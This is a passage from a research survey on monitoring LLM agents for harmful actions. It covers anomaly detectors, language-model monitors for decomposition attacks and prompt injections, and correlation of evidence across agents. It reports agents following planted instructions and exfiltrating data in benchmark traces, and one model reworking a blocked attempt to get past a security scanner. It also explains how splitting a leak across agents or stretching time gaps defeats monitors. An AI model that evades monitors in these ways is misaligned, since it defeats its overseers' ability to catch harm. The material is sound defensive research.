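KAIROS, presented in 2024, takes a stream of such edges from the operating system's audit records. A neural network keeps a summary of each node's past activity and uses it to predict the type of each new interaction, such as a read or a write. The network is trained only on benign activity, so a large prediction error suggests unusual activity. KAIROS groups the errors into time windows, links suspicious windows that share rare nodes, and raises an alert when their combined score passes a threshold.

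*Toward Practical and Usable Provenance-based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Bilot and Pasquier, 2025) describes Orthrus, which makes a similar prediction but reports individual nodes. Orthrus first converts file paths, command lines and network addresses into vectors, giving similar names similar vectors. It sets its threshold at the largest prediction error on a validation set. It then divides the nodes above the threshold into two clusters, reports the higher-scoring one, and follows cause and effect through the graph to find the rest of the attack. The threshold needs no manual tuning, but a single very odd event in the validation set could raise it enough to hide real attacks.

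### Why the published scores were too high

Papers on these systems had reported near-perfect detection. In *Sometimes Simpler is Better*, Bilot, Jiang and colleagues (2025) rebuilt eight of the systems in a common framework and concluded that they were not ready for practical use. Some had learned part of their text processing from the test data. Results also varied widely between repeated runs of the same system, and researchers had often tuned their own system but not the ones they compared it with.

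The way researchers labelled attacks also inflated the scores. Bilot and Pasquier describe three common methods.

| Method | What it labels as malicious | Why this is too generous |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood | Every node within two steps of an attack node | Includes harmless files and programs that happen to be nearby |
| Batch | A whole group of events or period of time | Includes ordinary work done at the same time |
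| Source | Everything that descends from a starting node | Includes normal activity by a program after its hijacking |

The researchers went through the datasets by hand and found between 41 and 123 nodes involved in the attacks, where earlier work had labelled thousands. Suppose a detector flags 5,000 nodes, all within two steps of an attack, but only 50 took part in it. An analyst would have to search through all 5,000 to find those 50. The detector's precision is still 100% under the neighbourhood method, because every flagged node is close enough to the attack to count as correct. If only the 50 count, its precision is 1%.

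Under the stricter labels, only Orthrus and a much simpler system, Velox, found every attack with high precision. Velox uses a small neural network, with no graph model, to predict each interaction from only the names of the two nodes. Bilot and colleagues report that a simple network of this kind matched the best published detection on five of seven datasets. Orthrus and Velox come from the group that designed the new evaluation, so an independent test would be useful.

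Even the corrected scores may be too optimistic. Bilot and Pasquier acknowledge that the datasets, which come from exercises run by the US defence research agency DARPA, contain artificial background activity and conspicuous attacks. Their main metric measures how well a system ranks attacks before anyone chooses an alert threshold, and *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026) points out that a system can rank attacks well and still raise thousands of alerts.

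Attackers can also make their activity resemble normal behaviour, a limitation that Heinzl and Nissl note for both system-call and provenance-graph detectors.

### Predicting an unsafe state

*ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) also learns from past runs, but it flags states that are likely to lead to harm, whether or not they are unusual. In one example, a household agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Experts choose a few yes-or-no questions, here whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether the time limit has passed. The answers form the agent's abstract state, and the state "on, away, too long" is unsafe.

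ProbGuard then counts how often recorded runs move from one state to another. If $n_{ij}$ runs' steps went from state $i$ to state $j$, out of $n_i$ steps from state $i$, the estimated probability is

$$\hat{P}(j \mid i) = \frac{n_{ij} + 1}{n_i + k_i},$$

where $k_i$ is the number of states that can follow $i$. The added 1 gives possible but unobserved moves a small probability. Impossible moves keep a probability of zero. From these estimates, a model checker computes the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state, and ProbGuard intervenes if this falls below a threshold.

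For the invented log, the unsafe state could be "customer data sent outside without approval". Suppose that in 100 past runs an unapproved link to customer data existed. In 64 of them the agent never sent it, in 30 an employee approved the recipient first, and in 6 the agent sent it without approval. The estimated probability of harm at 11:00 is then

$$\frac{6+1}{100+3} \approx 6.8\%.$$

A threshold of 95% safety would stop the run four hours before the leak, but it would also stop all the harmless runs that reach the same state. The benign twin would pass because its state includes the approval.

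Wang and Wei tested ProbGuard on simulated household tasks, with an agent based on GPT-4o mini. ProbGuard could stop the agent or warn it and let it reconsider.

| Required probability of safety | Response | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | none | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| 0.3 | Stop | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| 0.5 | Stop | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| 0.7 | Stop | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| 0.9 | Stop | 2.6% | 10.4% |
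| 0.9 | Warn | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the agent at the strictest threshold prevented most harm, mainly because the agent could no longer do most of its work. Warning the agent was a better compromise, since it was safer and more productive than stopping at 0.5. However, warnings depend on the agent heeding them, and an agent with a harmful goal might not.

The other test used self-driving software without a language model. ProbGuard warned of every violation in seven scenarios. At a threshold of 0.7, the warnings came up to 38.66 seconds ahead, but ProbGuard also flagged every safe run. At 0.3, it flagged no safe runs, and the warnings came 0.01 to 15.84 seconds ahead.

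ProbGuard learned from only 30 runs per task or scenario. For the household agent, Wang and Wei calculate that a formal guarantee on the estimates would take between 530 and about 100,000 runs. That guarantee would not cover a badly chosen set of statements. In the model, the future depends only on the current abstract state, so if the statements leave out approval, ProbGuard can't distinguish the twins.

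### Detectors trained on tool calls

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) learns from normal tool-call traces and checks new ones in two stages. The first stage checks the order of the calls. It groups tools into levels by the order in which they usually run, and allows tools on the same level to swap places. The second stage checks whether the data in the sequence looks like the data in normal ones. In the paper's example, a clinic's agent reads a patient's symptoms and then recommends a department. Recommending a department before reading the symptoms fails the first check, and sending a patient with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat specialist fails the second.

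TraceAegis achieved F1 scores of 0.93 on healthcare traces and 0.96 on corporate purchasing. The researchers built both test sets themselves, with anomalies that break either the order or the meaning of a sequence, the two things TraceAegis checks. Each set had 300 abnormal and 1,300 benign traces, a much higher share of abnormal behaviour than most companies would see. TraceAegis also never removes an ordering it has learned, so if the training traces include a leak, TraceAegis will keep accepting that sequence.

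A different design learns from attacks as well as ordinary work. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, trained classifiers on sessions labelled as benign or attacked and measured them by AUROC, the probability that a random attacked session gets a higher score than a random benign one (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect ranking).

| Input to the same type of neural network | AUROC, tasks also seen in training | AUROC, new tasks |
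|---|---|---|
| Tool names, response lengths and a hash of the arguments | 0.898 | 0.640 |
| Text of arguments and responses | 0.992 | 0.891 |

Without the text, the classifier had mostly learned which tools belonged to which task. When given the text, a simpler method based on decision trees reached 0.975 on new tasks, with a detection rate of 92.7% and a false-positive rate of 7.1%. At Snowflake's volume, that false-positive rate would produce almost 1,300 false flags a day. Part of the high detection rate may come from the classifier recognising one model's writing, because all the attacks targeted that model while the benign sessions came from eight.

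One of Zavrak's neural networks detected just 37% of the 57 attacks that changed only an argument, such as a file path. Zavrak also trained a network on benign sessions before training it on labelled ones, but this gave no reliable advantage. With only 5% of the labels, it lowered AUROC from 0.707 to 0.556. This result doesn't rule out learning from normal traces alone, because he used them only to pretrain a classifier.

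Other researchers have also moved away from generic anomaly detection. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) found that standard methods, applied to ready-made text vectors, could not distinguish valid agent plans from invalid ones, and trained a specialised network instead. *TrajAD* (2026) creates abnormal examples by altering correct runs. *OpenClawBench* (2026) provides 26,503 labelled runs for training such detectors, though only 440 have final human labels.

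### A baseline that keeps changing

Forrest's approach suits a program that executes the same code until someone updates it. An agent chooses its calls for each task, so its normal behaviour is much less stable. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) describes a fingerprint computed from an agent's last 20 events, which includes how often the agent uses each tool, how varied the arguments are, and the time between calls. All of these could change when the agent moves from booking travel to checking invoices.

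Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, show that the relation between run length and failure depends on the task. They looked for τ-bench runs in which the agent failed without reporting an error, which is a different problem from detecting attacks. Failed airline runs tended to be longer than successful ones, while failed retail runs were slightly shorter. A detector trained on airline runs to flag long runs as suspicious would do worse than guessing on retail runs.

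Changing a model can be just as disruptive. One of their detectors learned from successful runs and flagged runs with unusual text. Its AUROC was 0.805 when GPT-4o played the customer and fell to 0.547 when a different model did. The AUROC of another detector, which measured the agent's internal activations, rose from 0.781 to 0.810. Activations may therefore provide a steadier baseline, but a company that rents its model from another developer usually can't see them.

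A new prompt can have a similar effect. If a company tells its agent to look up every recipient in a directory before sending anything, every later run contains calls that aren't in the old baseline. For new model versions, *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending the agent until its operators have built and validated a new baseline. This is safe, but it halts the agent's work, and a company can't always control when a supplier changes its model.

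A separate baseline for each combination of task, prompt and model would reduce the problem but need more data. Ten tasks, three prompts and two models make 60 combinations, so a company with 600 runs a month would average only ten runs for each. Updating one baseline continuously needs less data, but a leak that happens every day would gradually become part of the baseline.

### Rare is not the same as harmful

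Even a perfect model of normal behaviour would mostly flag harmless work, because harmful runs are so rare. It might flag a yearly audit, an emergency repair or an employee's first day in a new job. Naagarajan and Streif found the same problem with failed runs and recommend using scores from such models to decide which runs people should review first.

Some harmful runs won't be rare. If employees often send client files through share links, the four calls in the invented log are routine. If the agent usually works without approvals, the benign version may even look stranger than the leak, because the approval is the most unusual event in the trace.

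## Language models that read the whole trace

A detector trained on ordinary runs can flag an unusual trace, but it can't identify what the agent was trying to do. A language model can read the user's messages, the tool calls and the results together, and it doesn't need training on the company's own runs. Someone gives it an instruction and the trace, and asks for a score.

### What the monitor reads, when and why

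Pramod and colleagues describe such a monitor by three choices: which part of the trace it reads, after which messages it gives a score, and how it arrives at the score. Most of their monitors rate suspicion from 1 to 10. If $\sigma_t$ is the score after message $t$ and $\theta$ is the threshold, the monitor raises its first flag at

$$t^*(\theta) = \min\{t : \sigma_t \geq \theta\}.$$

Suppose a monitor assigns scores of 2, 3, 6 and 9 to the four calls in the invented log. With a threshold of 5, it flags the run at 11:00, when the agent creates the share link. With a threshold of 8, it doesn't flag the run until the message at 15:00. The lower threshold leaves four more hours to intervene, but it also flags every harmless run that reaches a score of 5.

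The designer also has to decide what the model should score. Given the same text, the model can be prompted to rate either how malicious the tasks in the conversation are when taken together or how malicious the agent's latest action is. These two prompts lead to very different results, even though they sound almost the same.

### The sequential monitor for decomposition attacks

Chen, Joshi and colleagues (2025) proposed a monitor for decomposition attacks in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*. After each user request, the monitor reads all the requests so far, estimates the probability that they serve a harmful goal, and halts the conversation if that probability crosses a threshold. The researchers tested ten models as monitors. According to Pramod and colleagues, a small model with a well-designed prompt beat reasoning models at a fraction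 of the cost. The best prompts included worked examples or told the model to reason step by step.

The test had two gaps. Its conversations contained only user messages, so the monitor had no record of what an agent did. The test also counted a flag as correct at any point up to the request that made the harmful goal achievable, so a monitor could get full credit for flagging the first request.

Pramod and colleagues reran nine of the prompts on complete traces, using Google's Gemma 4 26B as the monitor. With each of the four prompts that included worked examples, the monitor gave the maximum score to between 10% and 31% of benign traces. No threshold can separate those traces from harmful ones with the same score, so none of the four prompts could meet a 10% limit on false positives. A prompt that works well with one model and one set of traces may therefore need retuning for others.

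### The harm window

Their own benchmark has about 6,200 traces and covers both decomposition attacks and prompt injections.

| Traces | Number | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposition, harmful | 582 | The user splits a harmful goal into 3 to 13 requests, and the agent carries them out |
| Decomposition, benign | 583 | The agent does an ordinary task with several steps |
| Decomposition, interleaved | 582 | Benign requests appear between the harmful ones |
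| Refusals | 1,644 | The agent starts on a harmful task, then declines to continue |
| Injection, harmful | 1,881 | The agent follows a planted instruction |
| Injection, benign | 947 | The agent rejects the planted instruction and finishes the user's task |

The traces are synthetic. The injection traces begin with recorded AgentDojo runs, and the decomposition traces use requests from Chen and colleagues' dataset. Gemma wrote the rest, including the tool results, and no tool ran.

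To score timing, the researchers mark three messages in each harmful trace. $E$ is the agent's first commitment to anything harmful, $O$ is its first commitment to the overall harmful goal, and $O_{\text{exec}}$ is the tool call that carries out that goal. The harm window is

$$W = [E,\ O_{\text{exec}}].$$

In one trace, the agent drafts a phishing e-mail at message 14 and commits to sending it at message 25. It collects passwords from the replies, logs in to a company's portal, and e-mails the stolen financial data to the attacker at message 68. The window for a timely first flag runs from message 25 to message 68. A first flag at message 14 is early, because an unsent draft hasn't harmed anyone, and one at message 71 is late.

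The median window is 10 messages long for decomposition attacks and 2 for injections, where the agent reads the planted instruction and acts on it almost at once. If the agent in the invented log is generally allowed to export customer records, the export, compression and link would probably all count as preparation, and the window would open only just before 15:00.

The aim is to get as many first flags as possible inside the window while flagging at most 10% of benign traces:

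$$\max_\theta P(t^*(\theta) \in W \mid \text{harmful}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(t^*(\theta) < \infty \mid \text{benign}) \leq 0.1.$$

### Judging the conversation or the action

Pramod and colleagues tested 17 configurations: 14 prompted monitors and 3 guard-model set-ups. They report AUC, the same measure as AUROC in the previous section, calculated from the highest score in each trace. If two harmful traces peak at 9 and 6 and two benign traces at 7 and 3, the harmful trace scores higher in three of the four harmful-benign pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold or on when the monitor gave its highest score.

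The table shows the main results with Gemma as the monitor. "Flagged" is the detection rate within the 10% limit, and a dash means no threshold met the limit.

| What the monitor reads | What it judges | Decomposition: AUC | Flagged | First flag in window | Injection: AUC | Flagged | First flag in window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest agent message | The action in it | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% | 0.921 | 81.5% | 62.4% |
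| Whole trace so far | Intent of the tasks together | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% | 0.521 | – | – |
| Whole trace so far | Latest action | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% | 0.985 | 99.7% | 94.9% |
| Quotes taken from the trace | The agent's suspiciousness | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% | 0.990 | 99.5% | 90.0% |

The monitor that judges intent does little better than chance on injections. Every injection trace contains a malicious instruction, including the benign traces, where the agent rejects it. When prompted to judge the whole conversation, the monitor gave 63% of the benign traces the maximum score. Prompting it to judge the agent's latest action instead fixes this with almost no loss of performance on decomposition attacks.

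The same pattern appeared with the other models that ran both prompts. On injections, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, had an AUC of 0.610 when judging intent and 0.976 when judging the action. Model size also affected results on injections. In one family of models, the share of attacks first flagged within the window rose from 26% with 2 billion parameters to 94% with 27 billion. On decomposition attacks, even the smallest model had an AUC of at least 0.90.

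Guard models did well on decomposition, with AUCs of 0.90 to 0.93, but worse on injections (0.80 for Llama Guard 4 and 0.63 for Qwen3Guard). They classify text by type of harmful content, and none of their categories covers an agent that follows an instruction its user didn't give.

The history still matters when the monitor judges actions. A monitor that reads only the latest message could miss a plan like the one OpenAI's long-running model carried out when it rearranged a blocked attempt to get it past a security scanner. OpenAI then added a monitor that reads the whole trace.

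### Why most misplaced flags are early

The table's 94.3% and 43.3% for the action-judging monitor come from different thresholds. Each is the best figure from any threshold that meets the false-positive limit, and a stricter threshold can improve the timing by suppressing an early flag. A company has to choose one threshold before it sees the attacks. When Pramod and colleagues chose one in advance using 58 benign traces, the results for decomposition attacks were much worse.

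| First flag | Share of harmful traces |
|---|---|
| Before the window | 74.0% |
| In the window | 21.4% |
| After the window | 0.6% |
| Never | 4.0% |

The false-positive rate was 13.0%, above the limit. In 500 repetitions with different benign traces, an average of 26% of this monitor's first flags fell in the window, compared with 33% for the simplest monitor, which reads one message at a time. Reading the whole trace therefore helps detect an attack but doesn't reliably help locate it.

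The researchers inspected 21 early flags from three monitors. Eighteen marked preparation, such as drafting a phishing message, forging a document or searching for a target's credentials. Two marked steps that were already harmful, so the label was a few messages late. One was plainly a mistake. The labels are uncertain, because Claude Opus 5 assigned them, and a model from another developer chose exactly the same message in only 27 of 40 traces.

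The monitor that judges intent also scores user messages, so it often flags too early, at the request just before the agent agrees to it. Counting only its scores on the agent's messages raises the share in the window from 16.6% to 41.0%.

An early flag on a phishing draft seems useful to me because it gives a person time to look before anyone receives the e-mail. Low timing scores therefore understate how much these monitors can help a review team. The scores matter more if a flag automatically stops the agent, because plenty of preparation never leads to harm.

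### Interleaved requests and refusals

A user might try to hide a decomposition attack among ordinary requests. In the interleaved traces, each gap between two harmful requests had a 50% chance of containing a benign one. With Gemma, detection rates fell by only 1 to 5 percentage points and AUC by at most 0.012. But these traces averaged just 42 messages, so the harmful requests were never far apart. An agent that works for days could put thousands of messages between harmful requests.

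Refusals cause much more trouble. The researchers copied the start of harmful traces and replaced the agent's next step with a refusal. If the agent refuses at its first chance to do something harmful, the action-judging monitor should not flag the trace. With Gemma, it flagged 46.9% of these traces, always before the refusal. Most other models flagged between 28% and 48%, far more than the 10% of ordinary benign traces that the threshold allowed.

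The monitor that judges intent flagged 95.1%, and it gave the refusal itself an average score of 9.3 out of 10. When an agent refuses to continue because the tasks look like fraud, the monitor apparently counts the refusal as further evidence of fraud.

Whether these flags are false positives depends on what the company wants to find. The agent did nothing harmful, so there was nothing to stop, and the flags use up reviewers' time. But the user did ask for something harmful, and a team looking for abusive accounts would want to know. A company could run a separate monitor for each purpose, with its own threshold.

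### AgentHazard and TraceSafe

In AgentHazard, a benchmark by Feng and colleagues, harm also results from a series of plausible steps, though about half of the tasks have three steps or fewer. Its 2,653 harmful tasks cover ten kinds of harm, such as data theft and privilege escalation, and ten ways to disguise it. In a typical task, the agent must fix a broken program, but the only valid fix produces something harmful.

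The guard models read only descriptions of the steps. They missed most of these tasks, and nearly all of them when given only the first step. In another test, Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose model, read what the agents had actually done up to each round and judged whether it was harmful. The agents ran in three frameworks, all on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

| Framework | Judged harmful after round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
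|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 33.5% | 42.9% | 45.0% |
| IFlow | 23.5% | 55.5% | 67.6% |
| OpenClaw | 29.9% | 62.4% | 68.1% |

The sharp rise in two of the frameworks supports reading several steps together. But a quarter to a third of the runs already looked harmful after the first round, when the descriptions had looked almost entirely innocent. So some of the evidence missing from the descriptions was in the agent's actions rather than in later requests.

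This result doesn't show that Gemini is a successful monitor, because the researchers told it the attack's objective and the category of harm, which a real monitor would have to work out. All the tasks were also harmful, so AgentHazard can't measure a false-positive rate.

*TraceSafe* (2026), a benchmark of guardrails for tool-calling traces, found that general-purpose models outperformed specialised guard models and that larger models were not consistently more accurate. It attributes most of the differences to how well a model reads the structured text of tool calls. Pramod and colleagues doubt this explanation. Their guard models had received several messages merged into one, and separating the messages changed AUC by at most 0.019. This is only a partial test, because a model can have trouble reading a tool call even when it appears in a separate message.

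### Giving the history to the agent itself

All these monitors are separate from the agent. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes ReDiR, a system that instead changes how the agent chooses its next action. Before each action, ReDiR compresses the trace so far into eight vectors and adds them to the agent's input. If the actions in the trace are harmful in combination, the vectors should steer the agent towards ending the task.

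The training relies on a difference in how models respond to the same task. A model may refuse a harmful task when someone states it plainly, yet carry it out in pieces. Dai and colleagues therefore state each task plainly, keep the model's safe refusals, and train the compression step so that the model gives the same refusal when it sees the scattered version. The agent's own parameters stay fixed. The training minimises

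$$L_{\text{safe}} + 3\,L_{\text{ret}},$$

where $L_{\text{safe}}$ is large if the agent fails to produce the safe refusal and $L_{\text{ret}}$ is large if its behaviour on benign tasks changes.

They trained it on 55 file-system tasks, then tested it on 295 tasks with other tools, including databases, terminals and websites. The table compares it with MAGE, which keeps a separate memory of safety-relevant evidence and judges each proposed action. The figures are the shares of attacks that succeeded.

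| Agent's model | No defence | MAGE | ReDiR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 59.0% | 25.4% | 6.1% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 41.0% | 15.9% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 63.4% | 33.6% | 6.8% |

ReDiR caused no needless refusals on 50 benign tasks. With so few tasks, the true rate could be as high as about 6%, which would be over 1,000 needless refusals a day at Snowflake's volume. In a smaller test, adding up to eight harmless requests before the final harmful one made little difference.

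Prompt injections were harder to stop. On AgentDojo, ReDiR lowered the success rate of attacks on the Qwen agent only from 20.7% to 13.1%. MAGE lowered it to 1.2%, but the agent then completed 69.1% of users' tasks instead of 83.5%. ReDiR's weaker result isn't surprising, since it was trained on harmful user requests, and an injected payment can look normal when stated plainly.

The method requires access to the model's internals, so a company that rents its model can't add it. It also doesn't produce a suspicion score for reviewers to sort by. *TRACE* (2026) compresses long traces in a similar way but gives a separate judgement of risk, which fits more easily into an existing review process.

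### Cost, unstable scores and reasons

A monitor that rereads the whole trace after every message becomes expensive as the trace grows. With $N$ messages of $\ell$ tokens each, it reads

$$\ell\,(1 + 2 + \cdots + N) = \frac{\ell N(N+1)}{2}$$

tokens. For 30 messages of 200 tokens, that is 93,000 tokens, compared with 6,000 for a single reading. For 1,000 such messages, it is about 100 million. Scoring only the agent's messages, or only calls that can change something, reduces the total.

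Delay also matters if the agent has to wait for a verdict. *ToolSafe* (2026) argues that monitors with elaborate reasoning and verification are too slow to check every tool call. ReDiR avoids a separate judge, but it still added 16–24% to the average time per action on harmful tasks.

More reasoning doesn't necessarily improve a model's verdicts. Pramod and colleagues compared four of Chen and colleagues' prompts with versions that asked for step-by-step reasoning. With Gemma, reasoning raised AUC by 0.013 to 0.036 and made the output 49 to 80 times as long where they recorded its length. With Qwen3.6, reasoning made the output 38 to 113 times as long and slightly lowered AUC for every prompt.

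The same model can also give the same trace different scores. The researchers averaged five answers per score where they could, to smooth out this variation. For Claude Haiku 4.5 they had only one whole-number answer per score, which left few usable thresholds. At a threshold of 9, the action-judging monitor flagged 14.5% of benign traces, which was over the limit. At 10, it flagged no benign traces but caught only 55% of the harmful decompositions.

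A monitor can fail without an error message. One configuration of Qwen3.6 used its whole output allowance on reasoning and never produced a score. The software recorded each missing score as the safest possible value, and AUC fell from 0.967 to 0.500. A company should treat a missing score as a fault and periodically check that the monitor's scores still span most of the scale.

Most of these monitors write a short reason before the score, but a plausible reason doesn't prove that the verdict is right. When a temporal rule fires, a reviewer can point to the message that was sent and the approval that was missing. Of the language-model monitors, the one that works from quotes comes closest to providing such specific evidence. One model call picks out at least five suspicious passages, and a second scores them along with the user's first message, without seeing the rest of the trace. A reviewer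 can look up the passages, but the first call may have left out the one that explains them.

### Combining a reader with rules

The strongest reason to accept these drawbacks is that a language model can read free text. The approvals in τ-bench appear only in the conversation, where a search of tool names can't find them. A stream of typed events also leaves out the wording of messages, which can itself be harmful. A rule, however, gives the same result every time and takes almost no compute to check.

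One way to combine rules with a model is to have the model read only the runs that the rules flag. Suppose the rules flag 70% of attacks and 30% of benign runs, roughly as the five general obligations did on AgentDojo. Suppose the model flags 95% of attacks and 10% of benign runs, and its errors are independent of the rules' errors.

| Condition for a flag | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
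|---|---|---|
| The rules flag the run | 70% | 30% |
| The model flags the run | 95% | 10% |
| Both flag it | 66.5% | 3% |
| Either flags it | 98.5% | 37% |

If a run goes to reviewers only when both the rules and the model flag it, the model only has to read the runs that the rules have flagged. At 18,000 mostly benign runs a day, it would read about 5,400 and pass about 540 to reviewers, instead of reading them all and passing on 1,800. The figure of 540 assumes that the rules and the model make errors independently, which is unlikely because both may flag an unusual but legitimate payment. The combination also can't detect any attack that the rules miss.

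A closer combination limits the model to extracting facts, which a temporal rule then checks. Suppose an employee in the benign twin wrote at 08:30, "The auditors can have the customer file today." The model extracts the approval, the recipient it covers and the message that contains it from the conversation. The rule checks whether the approval came before the 15:00 message and covered the address that message was sent to. The model can still misinterpret the employee's sentence, but a reviewer can check that one sentence instead of trusting a verdict on the whole trace. For rules that a company can state exactly, this seems better than a suspicion score. The score remains useful for runs that break no written rule.

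## Joining evidence across sessions, agents and machines

A monitor that reads one trace at a time, even in full, can miss a plan split across several agents. Suppose four agents share the work in the invented log. The first exports the customer records to `c.csv` in a shared folder at 09:00 and stops. A second agent, in another session, compresses the file at 09:20. A third creates the share link *L* at 11:00, and a fourth e-mails the link to the outside address at 15:00. The second agent's trace contains one compression and nothing else of interest. No monitor can find the leak from that trace alone, because an agent that was only tidying the folder would leave the same trace.

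Joining the four traces reproduces the invented log. `c.csv` appears in the first and second traces, `c.zip` in the second and third, and *L* in the third and fourth, so a program can merge them and apply the same patterns and rules as before. This works only if the logs use the same names. If one tool logs the path of `c.csv` and the next logs an internal file number, the chain breaks at 09:20.

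Comparing every pair of traces is rarely practical. The 18,000 traces that Snowflake processes in a day form about 162 million pairs, so a program has to start from values that several traces share. Intrusion analysts have worked on joining evidence across computers since the early 2000s, because an attacker who moves between computers leaves part of the evidence on each.

### Linking steps by what they make possible

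One early method, which Heinzl and Nissl trace to work by Ning and colleagues in 2002, starts from the alerts of ordinary intrusion detectors. An expert lists the prerequisites of each type of alert (what the attacker needs for that step) and its consequences (what the attacker has afterwards). In simplified form, the program links alert $a$ to alert $b$ when

$$C(a) \cap P(b) \neq \emptyset \quad \text{and} \quad t_a < t_b,$$

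that is, when a consequence of $a$ is a prerequisite of $b$ and $a$ came first.

In the invented log, the export has the consequence "`c.csv` holds customer records", which is a prerequisite for archiving those records. The same reasoning links the archive to the share link and the share link to the message. Nobody has to write down the whole plan, so the chain still forms if an agent posts `c.zip` on a forum instead, provided that somebody has described what a forum post requires.

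The method can also link actions when a step between them is missing from the logs. Of the 29 papers on alert correlation and plan recognition that Heinzl and Nissl audited, nine describe methods that hypothesize undetected steps or otherwise allow for missing observations. If the logs don't show the compression, such a program could hypothesize that something turned `c.csv` into `c.zip`, then search the raw records for confirmation.

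Ning and colleagues linked alerts, so a detector had already found something suspicious in each step. Because the four calls in the invented log raise no alerts, a company would have to link ordinary events instead. This is difficult because ordinary work also consists largely of steps that make the next step possible.

### Time limits along a chain

A chronicle is a set of events with limits on the time between them. Morin and Debar applied chronicles to intrusion alerts in 2003. For the leak, a chronicle might require

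$$0 < t_{\text{link}} - t_{\text{export}} \leq 4\text{h}, \qquad 0 < t_{\text{message}} - t_{\text{link}} \leq 6\text{h}.$$

The invented log matches because its gaps are two hours and four hours. An agent can escape detection by waiting longer, as it can with RTEC's deadlines, and Morin and Debar themselves noted that attackers can vary the gaps.

Chains of unknown length are harder. An agent may start a second agent, which starts a third. Heinzl and Nissl discuss the equivalent for programs, in which a downloaded file starts a process, that process starts others, and the last one sends data out, all within 72 hours of the download. A detector that restarts the 72-hour clock at every step would accept steps at hours 70 and 140, although the second comes 68 hours too late. To avoid this, the detector has to keep track of the download time along the whole chain. An extension of metric first-order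 temporal logic that allows recursive definitions can express this, but Heinzl and Nissl give no construction for it with basic chronicles.

### Attack stages and the rules in security products

HOLMES, a system from 2019, works on a provenance graph of programs and files. It first uses expert rules to map low-level events to the attacker's tactics, such as gaining access or stealing data. It then links these tactics into a smaller graph that follows the stages of an attack from entry to theft. An analyst sees a handful of stages instead of the very large number of events in the audit records. In one test scenario, HOLMES flagged the attack even though the records lacked some relevant events.

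HOLMES's designers chose the order of its stages. It uses tactics in the style of ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, but Heinzl and Nissl point out that ATT&CK's tactics are not meant to form a linear sequence. For example, an intruder can steal data on the first day and look for further access later.

Security teams more often use the correlation rules built into their products. Two widespread formats are Sigma's correlation rules and the sequences in Elastic's Event Query Language. An analyst can use either to match, for instance, three refusals followed by a success within an hour. Both formats have published specifications, but these describe the matching in prose, which can leave cases open, such as whether a success in the same second as the third refusal comes "after" it. Two products could therefore follow the same rule and return different results. Attackers can more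 easily evade a rule by slightly changing a command, and an analysis of public Sigma rules found many that were vulnerable to this.

### Who defines a campaign

A campaign is a set of steps that belong to one attack. Only some of the systems have a definition, separate from the program itself, of which sets of events count as a campaign.

| System | How it joins the evidence | Formal definition of a campaign |
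|---|---|---|
| Ning and colleagues, 2002 | Prerequisites and consequences | Yes |
| Morin and Debar, 2003 | Chronicles | Yes |
| Albanese and colleagues, 2011 | Attack graphs with times and probabilities | Yes |
| HOLMES, 2019 | Graph of attack stages | No, only a procedure for building the graph |
| RapSheet, 2020 | Graph of alerts, scored by the order of stages | No, only a scoring function |
| KRYSTAL, 2022 | Graph queries along causal paths | Partly, without time limits |
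| KAIROS, 2024 | Anomalous time windows merged into summary graphs | No |
| OCR-APT, 2025 | A language model assembles the story | No |
| Eckhoff and colleagues, 2025 | Temporal logic over a sequence of alerts | Yes, as a proof of concept |

Most newer systems that read raw audit data have dropped the formal definition. Without it, an analyst can judge whether a graph built by HOLMES is useful, but not whether it is correct. Eckhoff and colleagues reintroduced the definition, but they tested their approach on short traces and don't expect it to handle 100,000 alerts.

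Heinzl and Nissl distinguish a definition from three guarantees it does not provide: that the program computes the definition correctly, that somebody else can check an individual result, and that the result describes what happened. Mathematical proof can establish the first two. The third depends on the evidence, which is where most problems with joined logs arise.

### A credential read on one machine and used on another

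Heinzl and Nissl work through a four-step attack. An attacker reads a stored credential on machine A, a different process picks it up, somebody uses it to log on to machine B, and data leaves B.

| Step | What the records show | What an analyst must assume |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Process *p* on A read file *f* | *f* held the credential, *p* obtained it, and the system has not reused *p*'s process number |
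| 2 | Data flowed from *f*, or from *p*'s memory, to process *q* | The credential itself was in that data |
| 3 | User *u* logged on to B from a network address | *u* used this credential, the address belongs to A, and the read came before the logon |
| 4 | Process *r* on B sent data out | *r* belongs to *u*'s session, and the data came from A |

Every record in the middle column can be accurate even if the story is false. For example, a backup program could have read the file, *u* could have typed a password from memory, and *r* could have uploaded a scheduled report.

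The order in step 3 depends on two clocks. If the clocks of A and B can differ by at most $\delta$, the read certainly came first only when

$$t_3 - t_1 > \delta.$$

Suppose each clock is within 30 seconds of the correct time, so that $\delta$ is 60 seconds. A read at 10:00:00 on A's clock and a logon at 10:00:45 on B's could have happened in either order. If the logon is at 10:01:30 instead, the read must have come first.

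Agent logs can provide better evidence than operating system records that a credential passed from one agent to another. If the logs keep arguments and results in full, a program can check whether the same credential appears in the result of one agent's call and the arguments of another's. A match doesn't prove that the second agent got the credential from the first, because both could have found it on the same public website.

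### Six questions about the evidence

Heinzl and Nissl turn these assumptions into a checklist. For the leak by four agents, the questions would be:

- Does 09:20 mean when the agent compressed the file or when the record reached the log server?
- Does the order of events come from timestamps, from sequence numbers or from the data (nobody can link to `c.zip` before it exists), and does it hold across windows and machines?
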